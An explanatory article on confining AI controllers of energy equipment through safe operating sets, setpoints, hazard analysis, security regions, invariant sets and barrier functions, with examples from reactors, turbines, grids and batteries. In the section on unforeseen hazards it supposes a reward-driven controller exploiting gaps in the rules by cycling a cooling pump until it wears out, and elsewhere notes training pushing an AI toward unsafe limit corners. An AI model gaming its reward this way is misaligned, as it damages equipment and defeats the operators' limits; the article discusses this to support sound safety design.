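# Safe operating sets and restrictions on AI control of safety-critical energy equipment

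## AI controllers in energy equipment and the case for confining them

A safe operating set is a range of conditions in which a machine can keep running without breaking its physical limits. Engineers use such sets to restrict the automatic control of turbines, reactors, batteries and power grids, usually together with rules on what a controller may command and when it may be in control. The same methods apply to controllers that use artificial intelligence (AI), although engineers cannot tell how a trained network will behave by reading its program, as they can with written rules. Much of the equipment is safety-critical. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) uses that term for systems whose failure can harm users, the public or the environment, including grid, pipeline and reactor control.

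### The control loop

A household boiler and its hot-water tank form a simple control loop. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (Lademann, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger version at a research factory of the Technical University of Darmstadt. A gas boiler and two combined heat and power units (gas engines that supply both heat and electricity) feed a buffer tank, which serves the production machines and the building. A second store takes in excess heat and releases it later.

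The *state* of this equipment is its condition at one moment, meaning the temperatures in the tanks, which units are running and how long they have been running. A *controller* takes in these measurements and computes a *command*, such as starting the boiler and heating the water to a given temperature. Researchers in reinforcement learning call this an "action". *Actuators* such as pumps, valves and burners carry out the command. A production line may also start up and draw more heat. Engineers call a change like this, which the controller does not choose, a *disturbance*. Sensors then measure the new temperatures and the cycle repeats, every 180 seconds in the Darmstadt installation.

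A *protection system* is separate from the control loop. On a boiler it is typically a separate thermostat that cuts off the gas when the water gets too hot, whatever the controller is commanding. It prevents damage by stopping the plant, so a good controller is designed to keep the plant well away from the conditions that trigger it.

A conventional controller follows rules written by an engineer, such as the temperature at which a boiler switches on. Reinforcement learning instead trains a controller by trial and error to collect the most reward over time, and the designer decides what earns reward. The trained controller is usually a neural network, which passes numbers through layers of connected nodes. *Past, Present, and Future Applications of AI in the Nuclear Sector* (Dudenhoeffer, 2025) explains that training adjusts the nodes' weights until the inputs give the desired outputs. At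 Darmstadt, the learned controller chooses which units run and at what setting, while the older local control still handles the pumps and valves.

### What a boundary can limit

Limits can apply to the equipment's state, to the AI's commands, or to when the AI may be in control. The Darmstadt network uses all three kinds of limit. Its designers limit the state by requiring the middle of the buffer tank to stay between 45 and 85 °C during production, and between 40 and 85 °C when only the building needs heat. They limit the commands by giving the AI three options for each of four devices, 81 combinations in all, although the hardware accepts a continuous range of settings. The AI also cannot switch off an engine that has run for less than three hours. If the tank leaves its temperature range, the building's automation system puts the old rule-based controller back in charge, and the AI resumes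 only when the temperature is back in range.

None of these boundaries can replace the others. All 81 combinations may be harmless for a few minutes, but a boiler that stays on long enough will overheat the tank. A temperature limit prohibits overheating but doesn't specify the command that would prevent it. The old controller takes over after the temperature has passed the limit, which a slow hot-water tank can tolerate but a faster or more dangerous machine may not.

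For the same reason, it matters to distinguish two sets of states. The *limit region* contains every state in which no limit is currently broken. The *safe set* contains only those states in the limit region from which some permitted sequence of commands keeps the system within every limit from then on, for all the disturbances that the designers allow for. Suppose the tank is at 84 °C, both stores are nearly full, demand is low, and an engine started ten minutes ago. All temperatures are within bounds. But if the three-hour rule allows no exception, the tank will overheat, so this state is in the limit region but outside the safe set.

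### Where AI issues commands today

Some AI controllers already operate equipment in commercial plants. Yokogawa (2025), a Japanese automation company, announced that several reinforcement-learning agents directly control acid gas removal at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. The company trained the agents on a simulator, evaluated them, and introduced them in three phases through the plant's existing control system to keep its safety functions. The company reported initial savings of 10 to 15% in steam and amine (the liquid that absorbs the acid gas), though a detailed evaluation was still under way.

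Gas turbines have had similar AI controllers for longer. Siemens Energy's *GT Auto Tuner* adjusts combustion valves in a closed loop, using a control policy learned from recorded data. GE Vernova's tuning software sends new adjustments to the turbine every two seconds. Saker, a product manager at GE Vernova, describes the process in *The Benefit of AI/ML Solutions for Aeroderivative Gas Turbine Efficiency*. The software first maps the turbine's behaviour, then people supervise the building of a neural-network model. Only a model that passes quality checks may adjust flame temperatures. The software sits a level above the turbine's safety-critical control program, which limits what the software can do. Saker puts the fuel saving at 0.5 to 1%.

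AI control of nuclear equipment is at the demonstration stage. Idaho National Laboratory's *Researchers achieve remote, autonomous power control of a research reactor* (2026) describes a trial on PUR-1, a low-power reactor at Purdue University. Computers in Idaho sent commands to move an auxiliary control rod in the Indiana reactor, first through an ordinary digital control loop and then with a reinforcement-learning model in the loop. The aim was to smooth out small power fluctuations, and the reactor's own safety systems could override the commands throughout. In fusion research, *Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak* (2026) reports that a learned controller took over control of the plasma's vertical position in a real tokamak, a ring-shaped magnetic vessel. In simulation, the same controller, without retuning, corrected an initial offset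 in 10 to 19 milliseconds on four reconstructed versions of the machine, which is too fast for an operator to approve each command.

In the control rooms of power grids, AI mostly advises. In *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations*, Khuhro, who works for the company that built the system, says California's grid operator uses AI agents to review more than 500 requests a day to take generators or lines out of service. The review takes under eight minutes each night, and human reviewers see the evidence and make the final decision. The Electric Power Research Institute, an industry research body on the same panel, also keeps a human in the loop and manual control in its plans for future control rooms. Advice can still affect equipment, because a line goes out of service if a reviewer wrongly approves an outage.

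It is hard to say how much AI other grid operators' software contains. Idaho National Laboratory's *Artificial Intelligence in Energy Systems* sorts products by their AI features but warns that the entries rest on vendors' marketing claims, which the laboratory has not tested.

Most of the research remains in simulation, as Lademann and colleagues say of industrial energy systems. This is also true of heating and cooling in buildings, where the stakes are far lower. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026) cites an earlier survey by Wang and Hong in which only 11% of the reinforcement-learning studies had reached a real building. For grids, *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (Malik, 2026) tests an AI that disconnects lines and shifts generation, but only on simulated networks. More money is coming, at least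 for reactors. *Microsoft's $60 Million Genesis Mission Commitment Puts Nuclear AI at the Center* (Larson, 2026) reports on a partnership between Microsoft and the US Department of Energy to automate reactor control.

### One language model for three machines

Each controller above learned to operate one machine. Lee, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *A multi-domain physical AI agent for operating energy systems*, trained a single language model at the University of Illinois to operate a simulated reactor, a simulated steam turbine and a real benchtop hydraulic generator. They started from an open model with seven billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) and trained it further on 24,000 operating records. The model receives a text request that gives the machine, its present state and the desired power. It writes a short physical explanation and then the numbers of the command,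 which is not tested in a simulator first.

For the reactor, which starts at 250 MW of heat, the model chooses how far to lower the reactivity (the quantity that determines whether the chain reaction grows or dies away) and over how many seconds. Across 4,500 targets between 20 and 240 MW, the mean error was 0.75 MW, slightly better than the 0.84 MW of a model trained on the reactor alone, and fuel and coolant temperatures stayed below the test's limits in every run. For the turbine, the model sets the fuel and feedwater flows, and its mean error over 1,200 targets was 0.49 MW. These are good results, but simulators of the same kind produced both the training data and the test, so the errors measure how well the model learned the simulator, and a real plant would differ from it.

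The generator is a small physical device in which a pump drives water through a micro-turbine, and a language model sets the pump to reach power targets between 0.05 and 12 milliwatts. The model handled 455 consecutive requests over 53.6 minutes, taking about seven seconds for each, with a mean error of 0.41 mW. A second language model had a mean error of 0.21 mW. A software interlock was set to stop the pump at a pressure of 10 PSI. The pressure never exceeded 3.21 PSI in the first model's run, so that run provides no evidence of how the model behaves near a limit.

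The turbine tests came close to the simulator's operating limit. The simulator works only for steam with an enthalpy (heat content) of up to 3,900 kilojoules per kilogram, which, together with the largest feedwater flow allowed, caps output at 224.7 MW. The range of workable commands narrows as output approaches this cap. The permitted range of feedwater flow is 51.5 kg per second wide at 150 MW, 3.6 at 219.5 MW and only 0.2 at 224.5 MW. Lee and colleagues ran 50 targets between 218.4 and 225 MW, which they excluded from the evaluation. In 39 cases, the model's command exceeded the enthalpy limit and the simulator returned no result. A model trained only on the turbine did little better, failing in 35 cases.

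Lee and colleagues note that this is the edge of the simulator's range, not a plant failure, and every command exceeded it by less than 1.5%. The excess matters less than the model's issuing a command at all. Valid commands were scarce through most of that range and nonexistent above 224.7 MW, but the model kept producing fuel and water flows as before. A plausible reason is that the simulator records used in training included only successful runs, so the model had no turbine example of a request it should not answer.

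The model's written explanation is not a dependable warning either. In the reactor task, the model ended all 4,500 responses with the same assessment, in effect copied from the training records. Lee and colleagues leave open whether the explanations reflect how the model arrives at its numbers.

### The case for confinement and its price

A few lines of arithmetic would have caught all 39 commands. In the simulator the enthalpy of the steam depends on the ratio of the two flows:

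enthalpy out = enthalpy in + 45,000 × (fuel flow ÷ feedwater flow)

Feedwater at 250 °C brings in about 1,090 kJ/kg, so the limit of 3,900 kJ/kg allows about one kilogram of fuel at most for every sixteen kilograms of water. An engineer can check that rule by hand, test it at its edge, and show that it works for any pair of numbers the network might produce, but nobody can do the same for the network's seven billion parameters. The 4,500 good answers on the reactor are evidence only about those requests and similar ones, and the trouble on the turbine began just where the test range ended.

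The basic argument for confining an AI controller is that the safety claim then rests on a small component that people can check, so the large network, which they cannot check, only has to be useful. Engineers sometimes call this the safe use of AI, as distinct from safe AI. If the component examines every command and no command can bypass it, a mistake by the network wastes fuel or reduces output but does not break a limit. The safety claim also holds after the network is retrained, which matters because, as Lademann and colleagues point out, industrial plant keeps changing as parts wear and owners add new units.

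The argument holds only if the sensors are accurate, the formula fits the machine, and an acceptable command exists whenever the network's own is refused. The check must also look far enough ahead. Malik's grid controller simulates each proposed command one step into the future and rejects it if any line would exceed its rated load. Malik describes the resulting safety as independent of the quality of the learned controller, but the results suggest otherwise. On a small test network, in runs of at most 200 steps, the learned controller lasted 164 steps on average without the check and 188 with it, while random commands with the check lasted 102. If the check alone guaranteed safety, the random commands should have lasted as long as the learned ones. A likely explanation is that a grid can repeatedly pass a one-step test while drifting towards a condition that is inside the limit region but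 outside the safe set, and that no command can repair.

Confining an AI controller usually reduces its performance, but not always. Malik calls methods that rely on the safety check alone overly conservative, yet adding the check to the learned controller raised its reward in that same test. At Darmstadt, restricting each device to three options made operation steadier, but Lademann and colleagues acknowledge that it also limits how much the AI can save, since the best setting may lie between the permitted ones.

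On the Illinois turbine, an operator who kept the AI within the range where Lee and colleagues evaluated it would stop at 218.4 MW and give up 6.3 MW, close to 3% of the maximum. A plant seldom needs its last few megawatts, and a percentage of output can't be compared directly with a percentage of fuel. But Saker reports fuel savings of 0.5 to 1% from turbine tuning, and when the benefit is that small, the losses from an overly cautious boundary can easily exceed it.

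## Turning hazards into written limits

How much a boundary restricts operation depends on the numbers in it. Engineers find those numbers by starting from a harm and working back to an instrument reading. For example, an AI controller might set the charging current of a large grid battery, where the harm to prevent is a fire (the figures here are invented for illustration). A lithium-ion cell can catch fire once it is hot enough for reactions inside it to produce heat faster than the cell loses it, so engineers limit the core temperature of the hottest cell. If tests show that this self-heating starts at 80 °C, that is the point of damage, and the battery has to disconnect at a lower reading.

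### From the point of damage to a setting

The sensors sit on the casings of the cells, not in the cores. At full charging current, the engineers' thermal model puts the core 8 °C above the casing, and in tests the model was off by up to 3 °C. The sensor can read 2 °C too low. The casing also warms by up to 3 °C a minute, and a minute can pass between the measurement and the moment the switch opens. The highest safe reading at which to disconnect is therefore:

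80 − 8 (core to casing) − 3 (model error) − 2 (sensor error) − 3 (delay) = 64 °C

This is the protection system's setting. The AI needs a lower working limit, perhaps 58 °C, or ordinary temperature fluctuations would repeatedly trip the protection system and disconnect the battery.

Adding the model and sensor errors assumes that both reach their full size in the same direction at the same time. If the two errors are random and independent, engineers usually take the square root of the sum of their squares instead. That gives 3.6 °C rather than 5 °C and raises the setting to 65.4 °C. The allowance for delay is still applied in full because the delay always occurs.

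The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) accepts this way of combining errors for reactors. The NRC's *Setpoints for Safety-Related Instrumentation* (2021) endorses an industry standard under which the estimate of each random error must cover 95% of cases, with 95% confidence. Where engineers have too little data for that, they must use a bounding value and document why. They generally add errors in full when the errors depend on one another or always act in the same direction.

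The choice of method also matters for slow errors. In the guide's example, a pressure transmitter may drift by 0.25% of its range every six months, and the plant recalibrates it every 24 months. The total drift is 1% if it keeps going in one direction, or 0.5% if each six-month drift is independent of the others. For an instrument with a range of 1,500 psi, the margin would be 15 psi or 7.5 psi. The standard treats the larger estimate as cautious for setting the margin, but the smaller one as cautious for judging whether the instrument still works properly, because a generous tolerance could hide a fault.

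A limit can be calculated correctly and still be set wrongly on the equipment. The NRC reports that reactor operators found settings in their calibration procedures that conflicted with their own engineers' calculations, and that some settings may have let plants run outside the values their licences allowed. The same mistake in an AI controller's configuration would make every later check worthless, because the software would compare commands with the wrong limit.

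### Commands that are unsafe

The 64 °C setting comes from asking which states are dangerous. A hazard analysis also has to ask which commands are dangerous, and when. One widely used method is system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology developed. It treats an accident as a failure of control rather than a chain of broken parts. Analysts list the losses to prevent and the states that could lead to them, draw the loops of commands and measurements, and then examine each command in turn. Thomas (2020), in *STPA Introduction*, gives four ways in which a command can cause a hazard. For the battery, the command "charge at full current" could go wrong in all four:

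| How the command causes a hazard | Example | Resulting limit |
|---|---|---|
| The controller does not give it | The battery is empty when a plant needs backup power | Keep at least 40% charge |
| The controller gives it in the wrong conditions | Charging a freezing cell deposits lithium metal, which can short-circuit the cell | No charging while any cell is below 0 °C |
| It comes too early, too late or out of order | Charging starts before the cooling pump | Charge only after a sensor confirms coolant flow |
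| It stops too soon or lasts too long | Charging continues after the cells are full | Stop within one second of reaching maximum cell voltage |

Of these rules, only the minimum charge limits the state alone. The others tie the command to a state, an order of events or a length of time, so a list of maximum temperatures and voltages would miss most of them. With learned controllers, the size of a command also needs checking. *RL-STPA* (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, 2026) includes commands that are too strong or too weak among the common errors of reinforcement learning.

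Analysts can turn a hazard into a limit by inverting it, then add a rule for what must happen if the limit is broken. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) uses this procedure for AI coding agents inside AI companies, but it also works for energy equipment. For a battery, the hazard "a cell overheats" becomes the limit "no casing may exceed 64 °C", and the added rule is "if one does, the protection system must disconnect the battery within a minute". The added rule must include a time because, in the paper's analysis, delays in monitoring and intervention could make an otherwise correct command ineffective.

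A neural network makes the analysis harder, because no separate part of it corresponds to "start cooling" or "stop charging". Senczyszyn and colleagues instead divide the task into phases and test the trained controller in each one. Their example is a delivery drone, with phases for flying to a point, avoiding obstacles and landing. They add noise and delay to the sensors, make the motors respond up to five time steps late, and raise the wind speed to as much as 40 miles an hour. The conditions in which the controller still performs safely become its operating bounds, and the failures guide further training. For a turbine, the phases might be start-up, load changes and shutdown. These bounds come from tests, and Senczyszyn and colleagues state that the method gives no formal guarantee for a neural network.

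The Finnish research centre VTT applied STPA to a nuclear reactor's main steam isolation valve in 2014. NRC staff who took part in a study of the method judged it a suitable complement to the commission's existing reviews.

### The ladder of limits for a US reactor

Every US power reactor already runs within a written operating set. The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 50.36 Technical specifications*, which dates from 1968, requires each operating licence to include limits derived from the plant's safety analysis. The NRC's training manual *General Electric Advanced Technology Manual* explains that if the analysis assumes the pressure in the reactor's cooling system never exceeds 1,325 psi, that pressure becomes a limit.

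The rule ranks the limits. *Safety limits* come first and protect the physical barriers that hold back radioactive material. If a reactor exceeds one, the operator must shut it down, find the cause, and wait for the commission's permission to restart. *Limiting safety system settings* come next and are the readings at which automatic protection acts. Engineers must choose each setting so that the protection corrects the problem before the plant reaches the safety limit, as the 64 °C setting does for the battery.

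The lowest level, *limiting conditions for operation*, mostly concerns what the plant must have in working order. It includes the process variables and restrictions that the accident analysis starts from, and the equipment that would have to work in an accident. If a backup cooling pump breaks, the plant can be outside its permitted conditions even if every temperature and pressure is normal. The operator must then shut down the plant or follow a remedy in the licence, usually with a deadline for repair. An AI controller that receives only process measurements can't detect such a breach. It must also receive equipment status, or someone must narrow its permitted operating range when a pump fails.

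These limits apply whether a person, a conventional program or a neural network operates the controls. The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 53.710 Maintaining capabilities and availability of structures, systems, and components*, the newer rule for plants licensed under Part 53, keeps the limiting conditions for operation. Its operating limits cover anything that could stop a required safety function if the limit were exceeded, so they do not depend on a reactor having the same barriers as today's plants.

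### When every reading is within its limit

The simplest operating set gives each variable its own minimum and maximum. With two variables, the set is a rectangle, and engineers often call the general shape a box. A box is easy to check but can contain dangerous combinations of values.

Consider a generator that can supply up to 90 MW of real power, the limit of its turbine, and up to 60 megavars of reactive power, the limit of its rotor. (Reactive power flows back and forth between the generator and the grid in each cycle. It does no net work but supports the voltage.) Both also produce current in the generator's stationary windings, which at normal voltage can carry a combined load of 100 megavolt-amperes:

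√(real power² + reactive power²) ≤ 100

At 90 MW and 60 megavars, real and reactive power are each at their own limit, but the combined load is 108 MVA, which exceeds the rating. Heating rises with the square of the current, so the windings produce about 17% more heat than at their rating, and their insulation will fail early if this continues.

An engineer could shrink the box to a maximum of 80 MW and 60 megavars, so that the worst corner comes to exactly 100. But this lowers the generator's maximum output by 10 MW even when the grid needs no reactive power. Writing the formula itself into the limit is better, because it allows 90 MW with up to 43 megavars. Getting the limit right matters more with an AI controller than with a cautious human operator. If the AI earns reward for both kinds of power, training pushes it towards the worst corner, where both are highest.

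Reactor engineers deal with the same problem: water boils at a lower temperature when the pressure falls, so no single maximum temperature would suit every pressure. The Salem Study System's *TS 2.0 — Safety Limits and LSSS*, an unofficial draft page for the Salem plant in New Jersey, describes a safety limit for the reactor core that applies to a combination of power, pressure and coolant temperature. Operators read the limit from a chart.

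Capping each of an AI's outputs separately may not make it safe, because values within the caps can still be unsafe in combination. *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a report by the British safety consultancy Adelard for the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation, accepts that an AI may tune settings within a fixed range only if the designers can show that every combination in the range is safe. The generator's original box would not meet this condition.

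### Grid limits and security regions

Power grids have thermal, voltage and stability limits. A thermal limit caps the current in a line or transformer because current heats the metal. A hot line stretches and sags towards trees. Voltage limits keep the supply within a band, often about 5% either side of its intended value. Excessive voltage damages equipment, and voltage that drops too low can keep falling until the supply collapses.

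Stability limits keep distant generators turning in step. For a simple line, the power it carries depends on the voltages at its two ends, the line's reactance (its opposition to alternating current) and the angle by which one end's voltage wave leads the other's:

power = (voltage 1 × voltage 2 ÷ reactance) × sin(angle)

The power peaks at an angle of 90 degrees. Beyond that, the power falls as the angle grows, and the generators lose step. Suppose two identical lines run side by side and carry half of their joint maximum, at an angle of 30 degrees. If one line fails, the reactance doubles and the maximum halves, so the same power now needs an angle of 90 degrees, which leaves no margin even if the remaining line is still cool.

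For this reason, grid operators consider what would happen after a failure as well as the present readings. Under the N−1 rule, the rest of the grid must stay within its limits after the loss of any one line, transformer or generator. Suppose each of the two lines can carry 100 MW continuously and 120 MW for 15 minutes. At a total of 140 MW, each carries 70 MW, which is within its limit. But if one trips, the other has to carry all 140 MW and may trip too. The operators must therefore keep the total to 120 MW rather than 200 MW, and if one line fails, they have 15 minutes to reduce the load on the other to 100 MW.

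The state at 140 MW is in the limit region but outside the safe set, because designers must allow for disturbances such as the loss of a line. A one-step check like Malik's would approve 140 MW unless it also simulated each outage.

Since the 1970s, researchers have described these conditions as a *security region*, the set of all combinations of generation and demand at which the grid meets its limits, both as it stands and after each outage on a list. In a simplified linear model of the grid, each line limit after each outage becomes a flat boundary of this region. A grid with 1,000 lines has about two million such boundaries (1,000 outages, 999 remaining lines and two directions of flow), but most are irrelevant because others are tighter. Once engineers have found the relevant boundaries, a computer can check a command with simple arithmetic instead of a new simulation.

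However, the linear model leaves out voltage, and real stability boundaries are curved. The region also changes whenever a line goes out of service. An AI that switches lines, as Malik's does, changes the region each time it switches one, so a dangerous command could pass a check against the old network's region. The region also doesn't show whether operators can return to it after an outage. Determining that requires computing the states from which they can keep the system safe afterward.

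### Limits that move

The thermal limit of an overhead line depends on the weather. If the wind is steady and the sun's heat is ignored, the current a line can carry rises roughly with the square root of the difference between the line's maximum temperature and the air temperature. A line with a maximum of 75 °C can carry about 36% more at 10 °C than at 40 °C, because √(65 ÷ 35) is about 1.36. A fixed limit has to be set for a hot, still day, which wastes capacity most of the year.

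A limit that follows the weather recovers some of this capacity, but it needs a separate margin for errors in the weather measurement. The written limit must also specify what applies when the weather station fails, normally the old fixed value. A changing limit can also fall below the line's current load. If an AI loads a line to 130 MW on a windy afternoon and the wind drops in the evening, the line can overheat even though the AI has changed nothing. The AI therefore has to plan with the lowest limit likely over the next few hours, or keep enough generation ready to reduce the line's load in time.

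Other limits change with the condition of the plant. The Darmstadt tank, for example, may run cooler when production stops. Reactors have limits on how fast they may heat up and cool down, because uneven temperatures stress the thick steel of the vessel. Neutrons make that steel more brittle, so fewer combinations of pressure and temperature are permitted as the reactor ages. According to the NRC's training manual, some plants have moved the heat-up and cool-down limits out of the main licence document into a separate report. Software that enforces the limits then needs a way to receive each revision.

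### Where the AI itself works

All these limits describe the equipment. Engineers also need to know the conditions in which a learned controller performs well. Adelard therefore distinguishes three regions. The *safe region* contains the conditions in which the system remains safe, as determined by the hazard analysis. The *effective region* contains the conditions in which the AI is known to do its job, according to the supplier's specifications and tests. The *operational envelope* contains the conditions in which the owner expects to use the AI.

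The envelope should lie inside both of the other regions, because conditions can be within one but outside the other. The example battery is outside its safe region when its cells are at 70 °C, even if the AI is still meeting every request for power accurately. In the simulated Illinois turbine, workable commands still existed near 220 MW, but the language model usually missed them. A human operator or a conventional controller might have found them. If conditions drift out of the envelope but stay within both regions, the system may recover without help, but the monitors should intervene if conditions leave either region.

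Engineers can derive much of the safe region from physics, but they have to find a neural network's effective region largely by testing. With most conventional controllers, good results at two nearby points are fair evidence about the points between them. Adelard warns that this often fails for neural networks, where a small change in the input can produce a very different output. Engineers also can't test every point, because ten measurements with ten possible values each give ten billion states, which would take more than 2,000 years to test at the Illinois model's seven seconds per request.

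Training data from a real plant covers many hours of steady running and few emergencies, so the network may perform worst in emergencies, when good control matters most. The conditions it meets can also shift after testing. Adelard notes that an AI's performance depends on how often it meets each kind of input, and a slowly degrading sensor or a new pattern of operation can change those frequencies while every reading stays within its range.

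The practical answer is a smaller operating envelope with limits that instruments can check. A computer can test for "between 100 and 200 MW, all lines in service, air temperature above 0 °C", but not for "normal grid conditions". An owner could go further and allow only tested inputs, but Adelard points out that this would lose much of the benefit of using AI, which is its ability to handle new cases. That may be a small loss for a turbine that spends most of the year in a narrow range of output. On a grid, the combination of demand, weather and outages is new almost every day, so the AI would have little to do.

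### Hazards that nobody wrote down

Every method so far depends on someone thinking of the hazard. Thomas (2018), in *Digital I&C Lessons learned across industries*, told the NRC that most software-related accidents trace back to flawed requirements, so the programs often worked as specified. The studies behind this claim date from 1993 to 2004, before neural networks controlled much equipment, but learned controllers add to the problem because their designers specify less of their behaviour.

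During a wildfire in southern California in August 2016, a brief short circuit on a transmission line caused nearly 1,200 MW of solar generation to drop out. Many of the inverters, which connect solar panels to the grid, misread the distorted voltage as a fall in frequency. They were not broken, and they disconnected as their settings required. Planners had prepared for the loss of a line or a large power station, but not for a line fault that would switch off solar plants across a region.

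In the *STPA Handbook*, Leveson presents STPA as a way to find such interactions early, including accidents in which no component fails. It probably finds more than a list of component failures would. But Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that different analysts working from the same documents would plausibly produce different sets of hazards. That is a good reason to have two teams work separately and compare their lists, though agreement would not prove the list complete. Rueß and Burton (2022), in *Safe AI*, define the safety envelope as the set of *known* safe states and note that a system in open surroundings will encounter conditions its designers never considered.

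An AI can also exploit gaps in the rules that a human operator would leave alone. If the battery's limits cover temperature and voltage but not the cooling pump, a controller rewarded for saving energy might switch the pump on and off every few seconds, keeping the cells cool until the pump wore out. A minimum running time, like the three-hour rule for the engines at Darmstadt, prevents this, but only for equipment the designers thought to include. Senczyszyn and colleagues make the same criticism of safety filters, which work well against hazards the designers foresaw but poorly against unforeseen behaviour.

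Engineers can reduce the risk of missing a hazard by starting from conditions in which the plant has run for years and widening the operating set only after tests. This excludes many dangers without engineers having to name them, whereas starting from everything the machine can do and cutting out known hazards leaves every missed hazard inside the set. A pump could still wear out under a new pattern of commands, even if every temperature and voltage were familiar. The record of past operation therefore has to cover how often and how fast the old controller acted, as well as the states it kept the plant in.

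## Finding the states from which limits can always be kept

Even a complete list of limits doesn't show how close to them a machine can safely run, because the machine takes time to respond. Suppose a vessel must stay below 600 °C, and its temperature is rising by 2 °C per second. Full cooling slows that rise by 0.1 °C per second each second, so the temperature keeps rising for 20 seconds, at an average of 1 °C per second, and climbs another 20 °C. At 585 °C the vessel is still within its limit, but it will reach 605 °C whatever the controller does.

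The last safe temperature at this rate is therefore 580 °C, which brings the vessel just to its limit. If the cooling starts five seconds after the command, the vessel gains 10 °C in the meantime, and the last safe temperature drops to 570 °C. The climb also grows with the square of the rate:

climb = rate² ÷ (2 × 0.1) = 5 × rate²

| Rate of rise (°C per second) | Last safe temperature, immediate cooling | Last safe temperature, five-second delay |
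|---|---|---|
| 0 | 600 °C | 600 °C |
| 1 | 595 °C | 590 °C |
| 2 | 580 °C | 570 °C |
| 4 | 520 °C | 500 °C |

No single temperature limit can replace this table. A limit of 580 °C is far too high for a vessel heating at 4 °C per second, and 20 °C lower than necessary for a vessel whose temperature is steady. The state has to include the rate of rise as well as the temperature.

### Invariant sets

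A set of states is *forward invariant* under a particular controller if equipment that starts in the set never leaves it. A set is *controlled invariant* if some controller can make it forward invariant, which means every state in the set has at least one permitted command that keeps the equipment inside. Engineers call either property "robust" if it holds for every disturbance they allow for.

The vessel's limit region contains every state up to 600 °C. This region is not controlled invariant, because a vessel at 585 °C and rising at 2 °C per second will exceed 600 °C whatever the controller does. The safe set is the largest robust controlled invariant set inside the limit region. Smaller sets of this kind are also safe to use, but they exclude some states from which the plant could have stayed within the limit.

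Controlled invariance depends only on the plant, its actuators and the disturbances, whereas forward invariance also depends on the controller. An owner can therefore keep the same safe set after retraining an AI controller, but has to compute a new one after fitting a smaller cooling pump.

### Removing doomed states

To find the safe set, engineers can start with the whole limit region and remove the states that cannot stay in it. Call the limit region C₀, and let f be the plant model, which predicts the next state from the present state x and the command u. Each round produces a smaller set from the one before:

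Cₖ₊₁ = all states x in C₀ for which some permitted command u puts f(x, u) in Cₖ

The first round removes states that will break a limit within one step. The second removes states that can only move to those, and so on. When a round removes nothing, the calculation has reached a *fixed point*, and the remaining states form the safe set.

With five-second steps, a vessel heating at 2 °C per second gains 8.75 °C during the first step of full cooling, so the first round removes every state at that rate above 591.25 °C. The second round lowers this cutoff to 585 °C, the third to 581.25 °C and the fourth to 580 °C, and the fifth changes nothing. The state at 584 °C and that heating rate is therefore not removed until the third round. A one-step check like Malik's in effect stops after the first round. Stopping early is dangerous because it always leaves some states in the set from which the limit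 cannot be kept.

With disturbances, the controller has to choose its command before it knows which disturbance will come. If W contains every disturbance w that the designers allow for, the rule becomes:

Cₖ₊₁ = all states x in C₀ for which some permitted command u puts f(x, u, w) in Cₖ for every w in W

*On the Limits of Robust Control Under Adversarial Disturbances* (Trodden, Maestre and Ishii, 2025) uses this calculation for linear systems. Each round shrinks the current set by the largest disturbance, then finds the states from which the model can reach the shrunken set. If a chemical reaction in the vessel can speed up the temperature rise by 0.02 °C per second each second, full cooling slows the rise by only 0.08 °C per second each second. A vessel heating at 2 °C per second then climbs another 25 °C before the rise stops, so the last safe temperature at that rate is 575 °C.

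Temperature and rate vary continuously, so the rounds can go on forever, each removing a little less. Ait Si, Girard and Saoud (2026), in *Specification-aware Robustness Margins for Symbolic Controllers*, avoid this by dividing the states into a finite number of cells, which guarantees that the calculation ends. For each cell and command, they compute a region that contains every possible next state. A cell stays in the set after a round only if, for some command, every cell touching that region is still in the set. This approximation is conservative, so it excludes some usable states near the edge.

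### Barrier functions

A *barrier function* h describes a set of states with a single number, which is positive inside the set, zero on its edge and negative outside. The controller has to keep h from falling below zero. Forbidding h to fall at all would freeze the plant wherever it happened to be, so engineers let it fall, but more slowly as it nears zero:

dh/dt ≥ −α × h

Here dh/dt is the rate at which h changes, and α is a positive constant chosen by the designer. If h falls as fast as this rule allows, it shrinks by the same fraction every second, so it approaches zero but never crosses it. At the edge, where h is zero, the rule forbids any further fall. Afshari and Groß (2026), in *Constrained Grid-Forming Control for Photovoltaic Systems*, explain that a small α slows the approach to the edge, while a large α produces more abrupt action close to it.

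For the vessel, the obvious choice is h = 600 − T, where T is the temperature. But this h changes at the rate −r, where r is the rate of rise, and the cooling command doesn't appear in that expression. Cooling changes r first and T only later, so the rule would put no limit on the command until it was too late. The barrier function has to subtract the climb that the vessel can no longer avoid:

h = 600 − T − 5r² (while the temperature is rising; otherwise h = 600 − T)

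Let c be the slowing that the command produces, from 0 for no cooling to 0.1 for full cooling. Since T changes at the rate r, and r at the rate −c, h changes at the rate −r + 10rc. Putting that into the rule gives the least cooling that the controller may command:

c ≥ 0.1 × (1 − αh ÷ r)

With α at 0.1 per second and a rise of 2 °C per second, the rule requires no cooling at 560 °C, half cooling at 570 °C and full cooling at 580 °C. At 585 °C it requires cooling of 0.125, which is more than the cooler can deliver. A safety filter can apply this kind of rule to each AI command with a line or two of arithmetic.

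A function is a valid barrier only if, at every state in the set, some permitted command satisfies the rule. A simpler formula for the vessel would make the highest permitted rate proportional to the number of degrees remaining before 600 °C. If the formula allows 0.05 °C per second for each degree remaining, following that limit at 2 °C per second uses the cooler's full strength, and a higher allowance would require more cooling than is available. The formula is safe, but at 2 °C per second it permits temperatures only up to 560 °C, which is 20 °C lower than necessary.

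### What reachability analysis computes

Forward *reachability analysis* starts from a set of states and a fixed way of choosing commands, and finds every state the plant could enter within a given time. For example, vessels between 560 and 570 °C, rising at 1 to 2 °C per second under full cooling, will peak between 565 and 590 °C. None exceeds 600 °C, so all those starting states are safe with that controller. The result doesn't show whether a different controller could keep more starting states safe.

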